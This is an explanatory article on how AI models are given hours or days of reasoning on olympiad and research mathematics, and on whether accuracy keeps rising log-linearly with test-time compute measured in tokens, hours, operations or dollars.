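# Evidence from hours-long AI reasoning runs on olympiad and research mathematics

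## How AI models are given more time on a mathematics problem

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer mathematics questions by writing text. They tend to get more questions right when they write out a lot of working first. Since 2024, developers have extended the time spent on this working from seconds to minutes, then to hours, and in a few cases to days. The long runs began with olympiad problems for school students and moved during 2026 to research problems that no mathematician had solved. How much the extra hours help is still unsettled, partly because the early measurements came from short runs.

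### Tokens, training and thinking budgets

A model writes in tokens, each of which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. The model produces tokens one at a time, and each one takes computation, so longer working costs more money.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made the approach widely known. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. The o1 announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), says this training taught the model to correct its own mistakes, split tricky steps into simpler ones, and switch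 approach when the current one is failing.

Training compute is the computing used to build a model, and test-time compute is the computing the finished model uses while it works on a problem. The developer pays for training once, but whoever runs the model pays for test-time compute on every problem. A thinking budget is the limit on test-time compute for one problem, stated in tokens, hours or money. Outsiders can only guess at how to convert between these units. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of ChatGPT that uses more computing on each answer, takes very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

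A model can also spend part of its time on a problem training. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which continued training during the contest. It generated variations of the contest problems and learned from its proofs of them until it found a full solution.

### Ways to spend more on one problem

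The simplest way is a longer chain of reasoning, in which the model tries and drops ideas in writing before it commits to an answer. With parallel attempts, the model tries the same problem several times independently, and the developer keeps the best or most common answer. With checking and rewriting, the model writes a proof, criticises it and rewrites it until it finds no more faults. In formal proof search, a system looks for a proof written in a language such as Lean, whose software checks every step.

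Developers freely mix single chains of reasoning with independent tries. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that explores several possible solutions at the same time and combines them before it answers.

Parallel attempts only help if there is some way to choose among them. The o1 announcement reports results for two selection methods on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for strong high school students in the United States. On the 2024 papers, o1 averaged 11.1 correct answers out of 15 with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the average to 12.5, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a separately trained scoring function raised it to 13.9. Each step added 1.4 problems, but the second changed both the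 number of attempts and the selection method, so it's hard to say which caused the gain.

Selection matters a lot in some settings. OpenAI also entered a model related to o1 in a programming olympiad that allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points when its submissions were chosen using test cases and a scoring function, compared with the roughly 156 it would have scored if they had been picked at random from its attempts.

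Formal proof is the cleanest way to select correct proofs from a model's attempts, because the software rejects any proof with a gap and no person has to read the failures. But in 2024 people had to translate each olympiad problem into formal language by hand before AlphaProof could start, and if they had mistranslated one, a valid proof would have solved a different problem.

### The olympiad, the Putnam and open problems

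Much of the early evidence on long runs comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. According to the IMO's *What is IMO?*, the paper has six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. Contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days, without calculators. This averages 90 minutes per problem, compared with about 12 minutes on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

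The problems cover algebra, combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement), geometry and number theory. The third problem of each day is normally the hardest, so problems 3 and 6 matter most when assessing an AI result. Only a handful of the 600 or so contestants get a perfect score of 42 in a typical year, and in some years nobody does. About half receive medals, in a ratio of roughly one gold to two silvers to three bronzes, so the gold threshold varies from year to year. It was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, achieved the first perfect score by an AI in July 2026.

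Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations*, the leaders of each national team and a separate group of coordinators mark every solution independently against an agreed scheme, then meet to settle a whole-number score from 0 to 7. Partial progress can earn partial credit. The rules also ask countries to propose new problems that no other competition has used, which makes it less likely that the problems appear in a model's training text.

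Six problems is a very small sample for drawing a curve. One more solved problem raises the score by a sixth of the total, and solving five is weak evidence of whether a system's true success rate on such problems is 70% or 95%.

The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition is a similar yearly exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, with twelve proof problems in two three-hour sessions. Developers of formal provers, which write proofs in languages such as Lean, often test them on past Putnam problems.

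An open research problem is a question that nobody has answered. One example is the planar unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946: among a given number of points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly distance 1 apart? Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast that number can grow, and the conjecture remained open until OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) contrasts open problems with olympiad problems, which are hard puzzles with known answers.

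An olympiad contestant knows that a short solution exists, but an open problem may have no solution within reach, and often nobody knows whether to look for a proof or a disproof. That difference affects how people use a budget. When OpenAI set its agents (copies of a model that can run code and send each other messages) to work on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, it gave some groups the versions that would count as a proof and others the versions that would count as a disproof (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI, 2026). Groups working on whichever side is false can't find the proof they are looking for.

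First Proof is a set of research questions that falls between contest problems and open problems. Its authors knew each question had an answer because they had found proofs, but a model couldn't simply recall the proofs because they were unpublished.

### Why proofs are harder to grade than answers

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark an attempt by comparing two numbers. A proof runs to pages and can take a route the examiner never considered, and one unjustified step can invalidate it. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind that result, as saying that experts need hours to grade such proofs. Research proofs are even harder to grade, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on its attempts at First Proof's first ten questions, notes that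 correctness is hard to establish without expert review. By June 2026 the organisers had a second batch of questions, and mathematicians graded the results formally, as Nature reported.

A majority vote can choose among 64 attempts at an AIME question, because many of them will reach the same integer. This doesn't work for proofs, which will all be worded differently. Several will be wrong in ways that are easy to miss, and even those that reach the same conclusion may not have proved it. A person or another model therefore has to read them. If a model does, its judgement limits how much the extra hours of a long run help.

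### Do hours lie on the curve measured over minutes?

The o1 announcement included two plots of accuracy on the AIME, one against training compute and one against test-time compute. Accuracy rises smoothly in both, and both have a logarithmic horizontal axis. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on visual puzzles, described the second plot as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in test-time compute adds about the same number of percentage points.

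Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that charts with a logarithmic x-axis can make results look better than they are, because a straight line hides exponential growth in the compute used. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model's score rises ten points with each tenfold increase in running time. Extending a run from one minute to ten adds ten points, extending it to a hundred minutes adds ten more, and the next ten points require a run of nearly seventeen hours.

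These first curves covered short runs. In the thread that Willison quotes, Brown wrote that o1 thought for seconds, OpenAI's report-writing tool Deep Research for minutes, and the 2025 olympiad model for hours. ARC Prize needed 70 hours to run o1 on 400 puzzles, or about ten minutes per puzzle if it ran them one after another.

Runs of hours or days could follow the same curves, flatten out below them, or rise above them. At a constant rate of computing, going from ten minutes to four and a half hours is a 27-fold increase, or only about 1.4 tenfold steps, and going from ten minutes to three days is about 2.6. On the invented curve above, a three-day run would score 26 points higher than a ten-minute run. A result much better or worse than that would suggest that something had changed along the way.

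Extending the original plot can't settle this, because o1 already scored 93% on the AIME with 1,000 attempts, which left almost no room for longer runs to improve the score. Developers instead tested hours-long runs on harder problems, usually with a newer model and a different grading method, and often with many copies of the model working at once. Any of these changes could affect the score by itself.

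Sheryl Hsu, of OpenAI's 2025 olympiad team, said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that late in the project the team scaled the model's thinking up to hours, and that the extra time "gave surprising gains" on an internal test set. This suggests that the extra hours helped. But Hsu gave no figures in the interview, and the gains may have followed the earlier trend between thinking time and performance even though they surprised the team.

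The main runs and results from July 2024 to November 2026, in order of date:

- **July 2024:** AlphaProof and its companion AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 of 42 on that year's olympiad, taking minutes on one problem and up to three days on others, according to Google DeepMind.
- **July 2025:** An experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 of 42 within the contest's time limits.
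- **February 2026:** A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 spent roughly 12 hours on a problem in theoretical physics, in a passage that Huschenbeth (2026), in *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*, quotes from the company.
- **May 2026:** An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and OpenAI then measured how often its models succeeded at different budgets.
- **August 2026:** OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade.
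- **September 2026:** Nearly 100 OpenAI agents resolved a question about the Euler equations of fluid flow in about 50 hours, and a group of about 10,000 resolved the Navier–Stokes problem 88 hours after the first agents started.
- **October 2026:** OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.
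- **November 2026:** Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, while working with the company's internal Claude models, as djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recounts.

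## Hours, tokens and floating-point operations as measures of thinking time

The short-run curves plot accuracy against computing, so placing a long run on one of them requires knowing how much computing the run used. Elapsed time alone is not enough, because four hours could mean one copy of a small model writing slowly or thousands of copies of a large model writing fast. Developers can measure a run in elapsed hours, tokens generated, or floating-point operations, which are the additions and multiplications a chip carries out. Some developers give a cost in dollars instead.

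### Hours on the clock

Wall-clock time, the time from start to finish, depends on the chips, how busy they are, how fast the model writes and how many copies run at once. Even a simple test can give conflicting times. o1-preview, an early version of o1, took 70 hours on the puzzle test, or 10.5 minutes per puzzle, but the results table in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists an average of 4.2 minutes. OpenAI's older GPT-4o took 30 minutes in total, or 4.5 seconds per puzzle, but the table lists an average of 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds. o1-preview therefore took 140 times as long as GPT-4o by the total times, but 14 times as long by the listed averages. ARC Prize doesn't explain the mismatch. Running puzzles side by side would shorten the total, waiting for a busy service would lengthen it, and the two sets of figures may cover different puzzles.

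In a statement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that the company's model worked within the same time limit as the human olympiad contestants. But that limit doesn't restrict how many copies of a model can run at once, so hours alone don't measure how much computation was used. Noam Brown confirmed that the model scaled up its test-time compute but, according to the technology news site The Decoder, did not share the technical details.

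Wei also described progress in "reasoning time horizon", from about 0.1 minutes on an early benchmark to about 100 minutes on the olympiad. These are the times top human solvers need, not model run times.

The number of agents working in parallel can affect the number of tokens as much as running time does. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about loops in networks, it was prompted to spend at least 8 hours and use up to 64 agents, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The actual run may have differed. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, one agent would produce 1.44 million tokens in 8 hours, and 64 agents would produce about 92 million. That 64-fold increase is larger than the 48-fold increase from extending a run from ten minutes to eight hours.

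### Tokens

A token count stays the same when the chips get faster or the queue gets longer. Dividing it by the output speed gives the time for a single chain of reasoning. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, 200,000 tokens take about 67 minutes and 1.6 million take about 9 hours. At 100 tokens a second, the same work takes half as long.

This makes tokens a good measure for comparing runs of one model. They work less well across models, because models divide text into tokens differently and some write far more than others to make the same argument. A token from a large model also takes more computation than one from a small model. AI companies often don't disclose token counts. ARC Prize complained that OpenAI had "hard coded" one level of test-time compute into o1 and hidden the setting from developers.

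OpenAI disclosed that its Navier–Stokes run used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours and produced about 130 billion output tokens, an average of about 13 million per agent. If every agent ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, which is a plausible speed for one model writing continuously.

But not every agent ran throughout, because the clock started with the first agents and OpenAI moved others over from different problems after the 50-hour Euler run had succeeded. If the Euler work began at the same time as everything else, the agents that joined late had at most 38 hours and would have needed to write 95 tokens a second to reach 13 million. Agents also had to wait while their code ran. OpenAI switched to a further-trained version of the model during the effort, which may have changed the speed too. It's also unclear whether the 130 billion tokens came from every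 group on the problem or only from the group that found the solution. If they came from every group, more than 10,000 agents may have written them, and the average per agent would be below 13 million.

The 10,000 agents could generate 130 billion tokens in that time because each had its own chain of reasoning and they all worked at once. A single chain would have needed about 410,000 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second, it would have taken 82 years. A model generates the tokens in a chain in order, so a developer can't split one chain into 10,000 pieces and have them all generated at the same time.

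The Navier–Stokes run lasted about ten times as long as the 9-hour chain of 1.6 million tokens and used about 80,000 times as many tokens. On a logarithmic axis, that is one tenfold step in hours but nearly five in tokens. A reader who extended a curve by one step would expect much less from the run than a reader who extended it by five.

Output token counts also exclude the text that agents read, which takes computation to process. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages and could search a stored copy of the internet.

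### Floating-point operations

Of the three measures, the number of operations most closely tracks the amount of computing done. A model's parameters are the numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and these are called the active parameters. Producing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or about 2N operations for N active parameters. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token, so producing a million tokens with it takes about as much computing as producing ten million with a model that has 10 billion.

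Attention, the step that compares each new token with the earlier text, adds about 4 × L × d × n operations per token in a plain design. L is the number of layers (the stages of processing), d is the width (how many numbers represent a token at each stage), and n is the number of earlier tokens.

In a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,000, attention takes as many operations as everything else combined once there are about 78,000 tokens of earlier text. A chain of 200,000 tokens takes about 9 × 10^16 operations, while an unbroken chain of 1.6 million, eight times as long, takes about 3.6 × 10^18, or about 40 times as many. Eight separate chains of 200,000 tokens would take only eight times as many operations as one, so two runs with the same token count can differ fivefold in computing.

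The gap is probably smaller in real systems, because developers use forms of attention that need less computation and have models summarise their work instead of keeping all of it in context. Outsiders can't do the calculation for most of the systems relevant here. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes run, for example, includes neither a parameter count nor an operation count.

### What a dollar figure adds

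Prices partly adjust for differences between models, since developers usually charge more per token for models that are more expensive to run. A dollar figure can also include the cost of the text a model reads, and it helps other mathematicians judge whether they could afford to repeat the work.

OpenAI executives told reporters that solving Navier–Stokes cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In a blog post about OpenAI's announcement, Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used across all the attempted problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. This is consistent with the executives' figure, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI used a more capable internal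 model whose running costs it hasn't published, and a public price can be well above or below what the computing costs the company.

Prices can also be ambiguous. Willison understood OpenAI's figure for its ten August proofs as less than $2,000 per proof. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* gives roughly $2,000 for the tokens in the successful solutions, which could mean all ten together, or about $200 per proof on average. Either way, OpenAI applied GPT-5.6 Sol's prices to work done by an early version of Astra, so the figure is closer to a measure of tokens used than of money spent. Willison also noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success.

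### "Three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking"

OpenAI measured the computing used for its 372 October results in hours of ChatGPT Pro, and the average was three hours. That figure is what OpenAI called "the equivalent compute", not the time that the internal model behind the results ran. If that model needs four times as many operations per token as the Pro model, it generates a quarter as many tokens with the same amount of computing.

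Pro has also changed over time, so an hour of one version needn't involve the same amount of computation as an hour of another. OpenAI (2025) described o1-pro and o3-pro as versions of its models designed to think longer. The October announcement doesn't specify the version of Pro, its speed or how many chains of reasoning it runs at once.

Leech and colleagues' estimate of 1 to 20 million tokens is consistent with anything from a single fast chain to a few dozen chains running in parallel. At 50 tokens a second, one chain produces only 540,000 tokens in three hours, which is below their range. Producing 1 million tokens in that time requires about 93 tokens a second, which one fast chain or two slower ones could reach. Producing 20 million requires about 1,850 tokens a second, or 37 chains at 50 tokens a second each.

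A twentyfold range is about 1.3 tenfold increases, so if a score rose ten points with each tenfold increase in tokens, the uncertainty about tokens alone would move the expected score by 13 points.

OpenAI has said that almost every result came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). That rules out thousands of cooperating agents for the typical result, but it doesn't narrow the token range much, because what OpenAI counts as one agent might run several reasoning chains internally.

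The average also doesn't show how much computing varied between results. Leech and colleagues note that one of the most important results, on the Riemann zeta function, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more than three hours' worth of computing. A few results that used much more computing than the rest could pull the average well above what most results needed.

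The average also leaves out failed attempts. If the model spent the same three hours on each of the 4,000 or so problems it attempted, the total was about 12,000 Pro hours, or 32 for every result. The three-hour figure is more useful for estimating how long a successful attempt takes, and the 32-hour figure for estimating the Pro hours needed per result on a similar list of problems.

### Reporting scores against budget

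The developers' own accounts of these runs are hard to line up:

| Run | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 olympiad | Minutes on one problem, up to three days on others |
| OpenAI's model, 2025 olympiad | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 olympiad | Finished within the contest's time limits |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cycle double cover conjecture | A prompt asking for at least 8 hours and up to 64 agents |
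| OpenAI's ten proofs, August 2026 | About $2,000, in total or per proof, at another model's prices |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, September 2026 | 88 hours, about 10,000 agents, 130 billion output tokens, "millions of dollars" |
| OpenAI's 372 results, October 2026 | An average equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro |

ARC Prize argued in 2024 that there is no objective way to report a single score when a system can use varying amounts of test-time compute, and that comparisons have to include efficiency. In its tests, o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both solved about 21% of the public puzzles, but o1-preview took more than ten times as long.

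In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Brown said that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety, and called for curves of performance against compute. Because a model that looks harmless on a small compute budget might not be harmless on a large one, Brown also wanted companies to account for realistic high-compute use in their preparedness frameworks, the policies they use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

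The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in March 2026 that tests with modest compute limits seemed to understate what models could do on cybersecurity tasks. It then ran leading models with large compute budgets in several other fields, including mathematics, and concluded that fixed-budget tests can miss substantial gains.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that a score at a fixed budget gives most of the information needed if performance levels off early. A fixed budget is a problem when scores are still rising at large budgets. Whether they are still rising on hard mathematics is disputed, so we can't start by assuming that a fixed budget is enough.

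Mathematicians have asked for some of the missing information. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, draws on more than 600 survey replies. The group wants laboratories to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. For large batches, it also wants them to report how they chose the problems and how many other problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. OpenAI said it drew on this advice for its October release.

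Time and cost would still not be enough to place a run on a curve. A laboratory would also need to report at least the total number of tokens from all copies of the model, how many copies ran at once, and how many attempts it made on how many problems. The token total has to include checking and discarded attempts. Some answers in OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* were the best of a few attempts, chosen by people, so the length of the chosen attempt would understate the computation used. Comparing different models would also require an estimate of floating-point operations.

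The laboratory would then have to repeat the test with the same model on at least one other budget, because one run gives only one data point. Even the Navier–Stokes account covers only a single successful effort, with a model that changed partway through, so it doesn't establish the success rate at 130 billion tokens or whether 13 billion would have been enough.

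## The view that hours extend the same slowly rising curve

One view is that long runs continue the trend seen in short ones. If a laboratory tested one model at budgets from a minute to a day, the results would all fall on one curve, and each equal gain would take a fixed multiple of the compute needed for the one before. The day after OpenAI announced o1, ARC Prize made the general claim that accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute as long as the search has an external check that can recognise the answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has worked out what such a curve implies for costs.

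### The slope of the o1 plot

A log-linear curve has the form

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where a is the accuracy at one unit of compute and b is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase adds. OpenAI's 2024 plot of o1 on the AIME gave no way to work out b, because the compute axis had no numbers. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written in November 2025, used a later version of the plot that does have relative numbers. The axis covers almost exactly a hundredfold increase, over which accuracy climbs from roughly 20% to 80%. With the cheapest setting as the unit, a is about 20 and b is about 30.

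Ord found nearly the same slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of the AIME, and for several families of OpenAI models on ARC Prize's puzzles. The pattern is a rule of thumb, and Ord concedes that some models level off below 80% or follow a different slope, often a worse one. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, Epoch AI is wary of estimating slopes from a few points on a chart. The reply mainly criticizes Ord's comparison with the training plot, but the figure of 30 comes from the same pair of charts.

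At that slope, ten more points take 2.15 times the compute. One more point takes about 8% more compute, which adds five seconds to a one-minute run and nearly six hours to a three-day run.

Ord's Forethought essay on charts with a logarithmic axis describes exponentially rising costs as the typical mark of brute force. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but the published plot can't confirm it, because repeating a weaker model many times also gives a fairly straight line between about 20% and 80%. A steeper slope or a higher ceiling would be more convincing progress than making every run cheaper by the same factor, which only slides the curve to the left.

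Such slides still matter when comparing runs from different years. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. Epoch roughly estimates that, overall, the cost of a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. At Ord's slope, that would add 21 to 30 points a year at the same cost. A long run in 2026 could therefore land far above a line drawn in 2024 just because the model is newer, whereas the view is about what happens to one model as its budget grows.

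### Budget curves for newer models

Many curves have been published since the o1 plot, most of them over a narrow range of budgets. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics questions "improves logarithmically" with the number of thinking tokens it is allowed. The model generally stopped before using its whole budget, so the budgets on such a chart can be larger than the number of tokens used. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes log-linear returns on most tasks, but it compares only three effort settings, which is weak evidence for a trend. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, averaged just over 20,000 tokens per AIME problem, or about seven minutes at 50 tokens a second.

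Effort settings such as "high" and "max" mean different things for different models, as *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) notes in its tests on AIME 2026, so comparing curves also requires token counts.

The tightest fits come from *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026). For three model designs, a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis explains 95.5% to 99.7% of the variation in accuracy. However, the budgets ran only from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, a fourfold increase. The experimenters also produced the curve by cutting responses off at different lengths and scoring the truncated text, so part of the rise must come from more responses having time to finish.

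*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports results on AIME 2026 and on MathArena Apex 2025, a set of harder contest problems. Raising the model's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its average response from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on AIME and from 29,100 to 86,100 on Apex. Accuracy rose smoothly with effort. However, generating 86,100 tokens takes only about 29 minutes at 50 tokens a second, and that average is only about three times the Apex average at effort 25.

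For written proofs, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that the score on 30 advanced olympiad-style problems rose from 40.7 after one round of checking and rewriting to 53.4 after five. If every round used about the same amount of compute, that is a gain of about 18 points per tenfold increase in compute.

Only one of these curves reaches well into hours and days. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program from Meta that keeps a model working on a Lean proof until the checking software accepts it or the money runs out. Its successful attempts took up to 95 hours of active work. The paper also plots problems solved against dollars per problem. On 100 research-level statements that already had informal proofs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 66 with a limit of $25 per problem and 73 with a limit of $150. The cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 50 at under $0.30 per problem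 and 64 at $4.89.

That works out to about 9 points per tenfold increase for Gemini and at most 12 for DeepSeek. Both are far below Ord's figure of 30, though his came from a very different test. The gains continued but required steeply increasing resources, as the view predicts. However, two data points per model can't show whether the trend is a straight line.

Some results fit this view less well. *OProver* (2026) tested two formal provers on five benchmarks and found that the gain from each doubling of the budget shrank steadily, whereas on a log-linear curve it would stay constant. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the AIME accuracy of two smaller models peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell.

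### How repeated tries produce a straight line

A model can produce such a curve without getting better at thinking during a run. ARC Prize pointed out that o1's plot looked very much like a result by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and checked them automatically. His accuracy also rose log-linearly with the number of programs.

The mathematics is short. Suppose that a block of compute, perhaps 200,000 tokens, gives a model a chance q of solving a problem, and that every further block is a fresh, independent chance. The model fails K times in a row with probability (1 − q)^K, so its chance of success within K blocks is

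1 − (1 − q)^K

This view is the geometric baseline, which *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) compares with real runs on 57 olympiad problems. The baseline matches the runs well for two GPT models and poorly for Claude Opus 4.8.

For a single problem, the baseline is an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic axis, not a straight line. The chance of success stays near zero while K is much smaller than 1/q, climbs steeply around 1/q, and then levels off near 100%. For a hard problem, climbing from about 10% to 95% takes a thirtyfold increase in budget, or 1.5 orders of magnitude.

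The straight line appears when the problems in a test differ in difficulty. Take three invented problems with chances of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 per block:

| Blocks | q = 0.5 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.005 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40.1% | 4.9% | 48.3% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.4% | 39.4% | 79.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

The average gains 30 points, then 31, then 20 as the problems run out. No individual problem follows that line. Each tenfold increase in compute simply brings the next problem within reach. With a larger test whose difficulties were spread evenly over three powers of ten, each tenfold increase would add about a third of the problems. A wider spread would give a shallower slope. (The resemblance to o1's slope is a coincidence of the numbers chosen.)

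Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in models that are now old. In *Large Language Monkeys*, they sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Coverage often rose almost log-linearly with the number of answers over four orders of magnitude.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed that data for 128 mathematics problems. Each problem followed the geometric formula, while the average rose much more slowly. They proved that, for large K, the average failure rate shrinks in proportion to K^(−β) if the density of problems near q = 0 is proportional to q^(β−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is. This means there must be enough very hard problems to keep the average down after the model has solved the rest.

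With β = 0.3, for instance, each tenfold increase halves the failure rate, from 40% to 20% to 10%, so the gains in percentage points also halve. As β gets smaller, the difficulties are spread more evenly over powers of ten, and the line stays roughly straight for longer.

Budget curves for individual questions differ a lot in practice. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) sorted questions into four groups, a number its method required: easy questions, hard ones, ones with diminishing returns, and ones that respond well to more compute. When the researchers worked out the best way to divide a fixed budget, nearly all of the larger allocations went to the last group, a minority of the questions. An average curve over the whole set doesn't show this.

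### What the argument assumes

The baseline treats tries as independent, but in a single long chain of reasoning the model can build on earlier work or stay stuck on an earlier mistake. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) sampled 128 responses to each AIME 2025 problem and found several problems that a model rarely solved with shorter reasoning but solved reliably when it could use up to 128,000 tokens. The paper presents this as real scaling rather than simple repetition. It may be, but repetition alone also takes the hardest problem in the table from almost hopeless to almost certain. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with fresh attempts that use the same total number of tokens.

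The baseline also needs a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. When Brown and colleagues tested a small Llama model on a set of competition problems, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. When majority voting or a scoring model chose the answer, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

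Newer models still produce correct answers that selection methods miss. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) drew 80 responses to each of 186 contest problems from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at high effort, produced at least one correct answer on 93.5% of the problems, but neither voting nor an automatic scorer selected a correct answer every time one was available. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports a log-linear result on the AIME, on the condition that there is a high-quality method for combining or choosing answers. Lean meets that condition, but a defender of the view has to assume a good grader for ordinary written proofs.

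### Ceilings, saturated contests and the step from minutes to days

A straight line can't continue forever on a percentage scale. With a at 20 and b at 30, the formula reaches 100% at 464 times the starting compute and gives impossible scores after that. Ord accepts this and treats the line as the middle of an S-shaped curve. That can explain flattening when a model is close to a full score, but it makes the view harder to refute, since a defender can attribute any flattening to the top of the S. A model that levels off at 40% needs another explanation, such as a large group of problems that it can't solve.

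The AIME can't test the view either, because o1 had already come close to a perfect score, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports 100% on the 2026 exam with responses that would average about four minutes at 50 tokens a second. On older contests, models may also remember the answers. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model on low effort answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly with about ten tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions on the 2026 exam. Remembered answers are correct at every token budget, so they raise the start of the curve and make its slope shallower.

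A defender of this view can reply that the same slow rise reappears on harder problems. The Apex and Lean results partly support this. But a new test has its own a and b, so nobody can infer its slope from the old test.

The weakest step in this view is extending the line from minutes to days. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used about 1.5 million times as many tokens as DeepSeek's average response on Apex, or 6.2 tenfold steps. At Ord's slope, that would add 185 percentage points, so the run can't be a point on any contest's curve. The task was also much larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to what a human would cost on the same task. By that definition, a week spent on a problem that would take a mathematician years may not be inference scaling.

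Some direct evidence supports extending a curve over short distances. *s1* (2025) describes keeping a model from finishing by adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning two, four or six times, and reports that the trend "extrapolates to some extent". Schaeffer and colleagues offer a better method than extending a straight line. They estimate how single-try success rates vary across problems, then calculate the average success rate for any number of tries. On artificial data, this matched the accuracy of ordinary curve fitting with 100 to 10,000 times less compute.

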